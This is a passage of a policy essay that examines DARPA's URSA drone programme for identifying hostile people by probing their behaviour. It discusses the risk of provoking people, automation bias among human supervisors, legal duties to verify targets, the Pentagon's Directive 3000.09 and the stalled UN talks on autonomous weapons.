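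URSA only partly fits the pattern. DARPA said it needed "significant advances" in most of the system, so it was hardly presenting the problem as small, and Root publicly expressed greater doubts. Admitting a gap also does not prove that a programme is bad, since all research starts with something that does not work yet, and AI has since closed many gaps that once looked just as wide.

The criticism is stronger against DARPA's assumptions. Its programme page describes the task as telling apart "the subtle differences between hostile and innocent people", which assumes that such differences exist and show in behaviour. More research can improve the sensors and software, but it may also show that the two groups respond too similarly to tell apart. DARPA came close to conceding this for now in its call for NEED. It described human inference, "replete with cognitive bias and imperfect memory",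 as still the most reliable way to tell who might be a threat, and then asked for new ideas for machines that could do better.

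## Whether probing and human supervision protect civilians

A drone's probe may leave a man and his neighbours angrier than before, even if the software reads his response correctly. URSA's defenders relied on two protections. The drones would start with gentle probes of people who had given some cause for suspicion, and a human would make the important decisions.

### Whether the drones would calm or provoke

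Root acknowledged that probing could do harm. Besides worrying about "terrorizing the population", he told Nextgov/FCW that URSA "could absolutely make the situation worse" and that nobody would respond well to a ground robot crawling up to them. He still thought such an approach was appropriate at some point, "to let people know we're serious". But a probe that does this is also a threat, and people's responses to a threat reflect their fear as well as their intent.

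His safeguard was a scale of harm that ran from a spoken message up to warning shots, which he hoped would never be necessary. He also wanted the drones to probe only people who had already aroused some suspicion. This rule limits how many people the drones probe, but most of those people could still be harmless. In the earlier example of a district of 10,000 people, the first screen would send the drones to 16 fighters and 499 civilians.

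The rule is also hard to reconcile with Root's wish to warn everyone that a patrol was coming, because an announcement over a street reaches people who have done nothing suspicious. If staying outdoors afterwards counts as suspicious, the drones have created the suspicion that was supposed to exist before they acted.

A gradual scale also uses the harsher measures on people who did not respond to the milder ones, including many who could not hear or understand them. People cannot learn from a flash-bang what they are supposed to do next.

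There is a little evidence on how people react to approaching drones. *Human-Centric Aware UAV Trajectory Planning in Search and Rescue Missions* (Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez, 2024) surveyed 150 people online. Each person watched videos of one of five versions of a drone and said how likely people would be to run if it approached at 5, 20 or 50 km/h. Respondents thought running was more likely when the drone was faster and less likely when it was shaped like a dog. The standard drone with a neutral voice got the highest rating for anger if it malfunctioned, 6 out of 10.

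The participants answered hypothetical questions about a rescue drone and were in no danger. Civilians in a war would probably run sooner. But if the result holds at all, whether people run depends partly on how the drone flies, and URSA's software would have had to allow for that before treating running away as a sign of guilt.

### NEED and the search for gentler probes

DARPA asked for research on the risk of provocation. On 16 October 2020 it posted the call for NEED (Non-Escalatory Engagement to reduce Dimensionality), with awards of up to $1 million each, according to Intelligence Community News. Applicants had to describe ten "engagements", or staged encounters between an autonomous vehicle and city residents. Each engagement had to produce evidence of a particular threat, such as an ambush, smuggling or the planting of explosives.

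Route Fifty gives the example of someone loitering near a military installation, who may be waiting for a bus or studying the guards. An autonomous vehicle blocks his view. He was probably watching the installation if he moves to regain it, and probably waiting for the bus if he stays in his seat.

This is a much better probe than a loudspeaker. The vehicle gives no order, so the man cannot misunderstand or defy one, and the test works equally well if he is deaf. He may never know that anyone tested him. The probe can still fail, because people waiting for a bus also want to see the road, and a trained observer could stay put and let a colleague take over. It also works only against threats that need a line of sight. NEED's list of responses for the vehicles to detect included compliance with a request to turn around, which has most of the same problems as the loudspeaker.

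DARPA set no target for accuracy, but its testing plan was sound in one respect. It intended to compare NEED with people working unaided and with people helped by machines that only watched. The first comparison would test Root's claim that URSA would be better than "the nothing we have now". The second would show what probing adds to watching. If it adds nothing, there is no reason to disturb people with drones.

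The risk of provoking people got weaker treatment. Applicants would estimate how likely each engagement was to escalate a situation, while commanders at URSA's testbed would judge whether it produced more intelligence. Route Fifty mentions no plan to measure whether residents became more frightened or hostile, and test participants would be a poor guide to that anyway. A search found announcements of NEED but no results from it, so it is not publicly known whether gentler probes worked.

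### What is left for the human to decide

DARPA answered most objections by saying that humans would make the final decision. Root told Defense One much the same about judging the risk a person posed. Paul Scharre, one of URSA's advisers, made a slightly different distinction, between machines that report facts and machines that make judgments.

URSA seems to pass Scharre's test, since the drones report to a human, who makes the judgment. But the way a system presents its facts, which also concerned him, can make his distinction hard to apply. For example, "He ignored three warnings" looks like a fact, but it assumes that the man heard and understood the warnings and that the software followed the same man throughout. A soldier who reads it will expect an attacker. Another summary of the same events might say that a drone played a message on a noisy street, a man went indoors, and someone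 who is probably the same man came out and kept walking.

Before anyone writes a summary, the software has also chosen whom to approach, so the soldier gets a folder on one man and nothing on the forty other people in the street, some of whom would have ignored a drone too. The folder itself will look like evidence against him. By the time the soldier meets him, three drones have chased him, and he may be running or shouting only because of these probes. The software has still singled him out, even if the report calls him a "person of interest" and leaves out the most dangerous word.

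Scharre and Root both wanted humans involved because machines lack context. That is a good argument for relying on a soldier in the street, who can look at a man and see a hearing aid or a bag of shopping. It is a weaker argument for relying on a remote supervisor, who sees him only through the drones and can catch a mistake only if it shows in what the system sends.

Even then, the supervisor may accept the machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. A patrol about to turn a corner has strong reason to do so. None of the public accounts of URSA reports a test of how often supervisors overruled the system, or whether they were right when they did. Those figures would be better evidence of the value of human supervision than any assurance that a human decides.

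Writing about ASIMOV in The New Republic, Jeremy Davis warned about soldiers who blame the computer. His warning covers two problems that URSA could share. A soldier may trust the folder too much, or he may decide for his own reasons and use the folder as an excuse afterwards. Better training and a clearer interface could reduce the first problem, but the second calls for investigators to ask what the soldier saw for himself.

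### Doubt and the law

Failing an URSA probe makes a person more suspect but doesn't establish who they are. Even under favourable assumptions, about half of the people who ignored three warnings could be civilians. The legal presumption that a person of unknown status is a civilian would still protect everyone in this group until the soldiers had better evidence.

Daniels and Williams based their requirement that a system refer uncertain cases to an operator with time to review them on this presumption. The requirement is sensible, but it works only if the software detects its own uncertainty. If it wrongly rated a deaf man as almost certainly hostile because he had ignored several warnings, it would not refer his case to anyone.

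Checking also takes a lot of work. Suppose the drones in the district of 10,000 give each of the 515 people they pick out up to three warnings, stopping once the person complies. On the earlier assumptions about who ignores warnings, including the 1% of civilians who cannot perceive any, the drones would give about 670 warnings, and only about 17 people would ignore all three and reach the supervisor as alerts. A supervisor could study 17 cases with some care, but approving every warning would take about forty times as many decisions. A compromise is to let the drones give the first, spoken warning on their own but require approval for the second and third steps, which would take about 150 decisions. On Daniels and Williams's reasoning, the flash-bang is one of the steps that most need approval.

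Soldiers also have a duty to verify their targets. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the law professor Aurel Sari divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that this is the particular person or object to attack. Sari was writing about autonomous weapons, but URSA's drones would do much of this work, gathering the information and keeping track of the person. The soldiers would have to assess the reliability of a summary they had not helped to make. If the software had confused two men at the second door, the soldiers would have a detailed record of the wrong man.

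URSA does have an advantage over the weapons Sari discusses. He argues that handing control back to a human before an attack slows an autonomous weapon so much that it defeats the weapon's purpose. URSA's purpose was to give soldiers more time, so a pause for checking fits that purpose, provided that the drones find people early enough. A man 200 metres away who walks towards the soldiers at 5 km/h would reach them in about two and a half minutes.

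### Whether the Pentagon's rules or a treaty would apply

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The current text appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest update in March 2026. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered a new version within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and a limited search found no replacement.

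The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected, according to the definitions quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. URSA's cameras and loudspeakers do not attack anyone, so most of the system would probably fall outside the directive.

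The flash-bang is the difficult case because, if it counts as a weapon and no operator approved its use, a machine selected and engaged a person. Part of a programme that Daniels and Williams said "is not a weapons system" would then meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Requiring an operator to choose the person first would avoid this with little effect on the mission.

Coverage by the directive would not guarantee much. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition, and Just Security notes that operators need not be in constant control. A defence official gave a stronger assurance in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, claiming that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The official also said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully.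 With URSA, that could make a soldier answerable for a report he had no practical way to check.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the directive's review. But even a stricter review would not cover a system outside the directive's definition. CSIS's proposal would come closer to covering URSA, because it would treat the software that runs the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

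In September 2026, a UN expert group adopted a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It covers systems that can identify, select and fatally engage a target without a human operator's intervention. It would not cover a system that only identifies people, except perhaps where that system's sensors feed an autonomous weapon. A binding rule is not close either. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that the November conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc, in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), expects talks to continue until 2028.

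### The arms-control case

Lennon, in *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’*, reports that Human Rights Watch objects to "digital dehumanisation", in which AI makes life-altering decisions about people in policing and border control as well as war. The group's Mary Wareham warned that people with disabilities are at particular risk because of how they move, and that a machine could mistake a wheelchair for a weapon. DARPA's scenario shows how a similar mistake could happen without any weapon. The last thing the drones report before the alert is that the person has not changed gait or direction, and some people cannot easily change their gait.

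Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, asked whether the manufacturer or the person who programmed the algorithm would be accountable for a crime. After the Geneva conference, she also warned about "AI in the targeting cycle", a phrase that could include software that finds people for others to attack.

In an interview with Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman objected that "combatant" and "noncombatant" are not stable categories, particularly where fighters wear no uniform and live among civilians. A machine can learn to sort pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, she argued, because people already agree on which is which, and she doubted that more money would make the military categories as stable. She also distinguished two kinds of precision that the military tends to conflate, hitting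 the chosen target and choosing the right one. She saw automated identification as the next step towards weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves.

None of these critics was discussing URSA, but their arguments apply to it. URSA would sort people by behaviour that often does not show which side they are on, and it would be least accurate for people who move or hear differently. A soldier in a hurry would then act on the result. To turn the system into a weapon, the military would mainly need to arm one of the drones.

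Dehumanisation is a weak objection on its own, unless the drones treat people worse than a patrol without them would. A nervous soldier with a rifle also judges strangers by how they walk. One applicant for ASIMOV told The New Republic that, in theory, an AI could follow the law of armed conflict far more strictly than people do. URSA might also give a harmless man several chances to turn back before he met anyone armed. NEED's comparison with unaided humans could have provided some evidence on whether the drones treat people worse if DARPA had also measured fear and anger.

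This reply is weaker against Suchman's point about categories, which existing weapons support. Israel's Harpy drone, in use since the early 1990s, circles an area, compares the signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. Machines could do this decades ago because military radars emit recognisable signals. A person who intends to attack a patrol emits no such signal, and URSA's probes were meant to elicit one.

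The claim that identification leads to automatic attack is harder to sustain. Anduril, an American arms company, makes the Altius, an armed drone that can recognise and track targets and could plausibly carry out a whole attack alone. According to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to engage. This is the company's account of its own product, and there is no evidence of how carefully operators decide. Still, it suggests that a military can require a human decision even when the system could attack without one. The safeguard then depends on policy, which officials can change without building a new aircraft.

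Unlike URSA, the Altius carries a weapon and does not question anyone before an attack. Its operator at least has a clear choice between attacking and aborting. The choice would be less clear for URSA's supervisor, who would see a summary only after the software had selected whom to follow and which of that person's actions to report.
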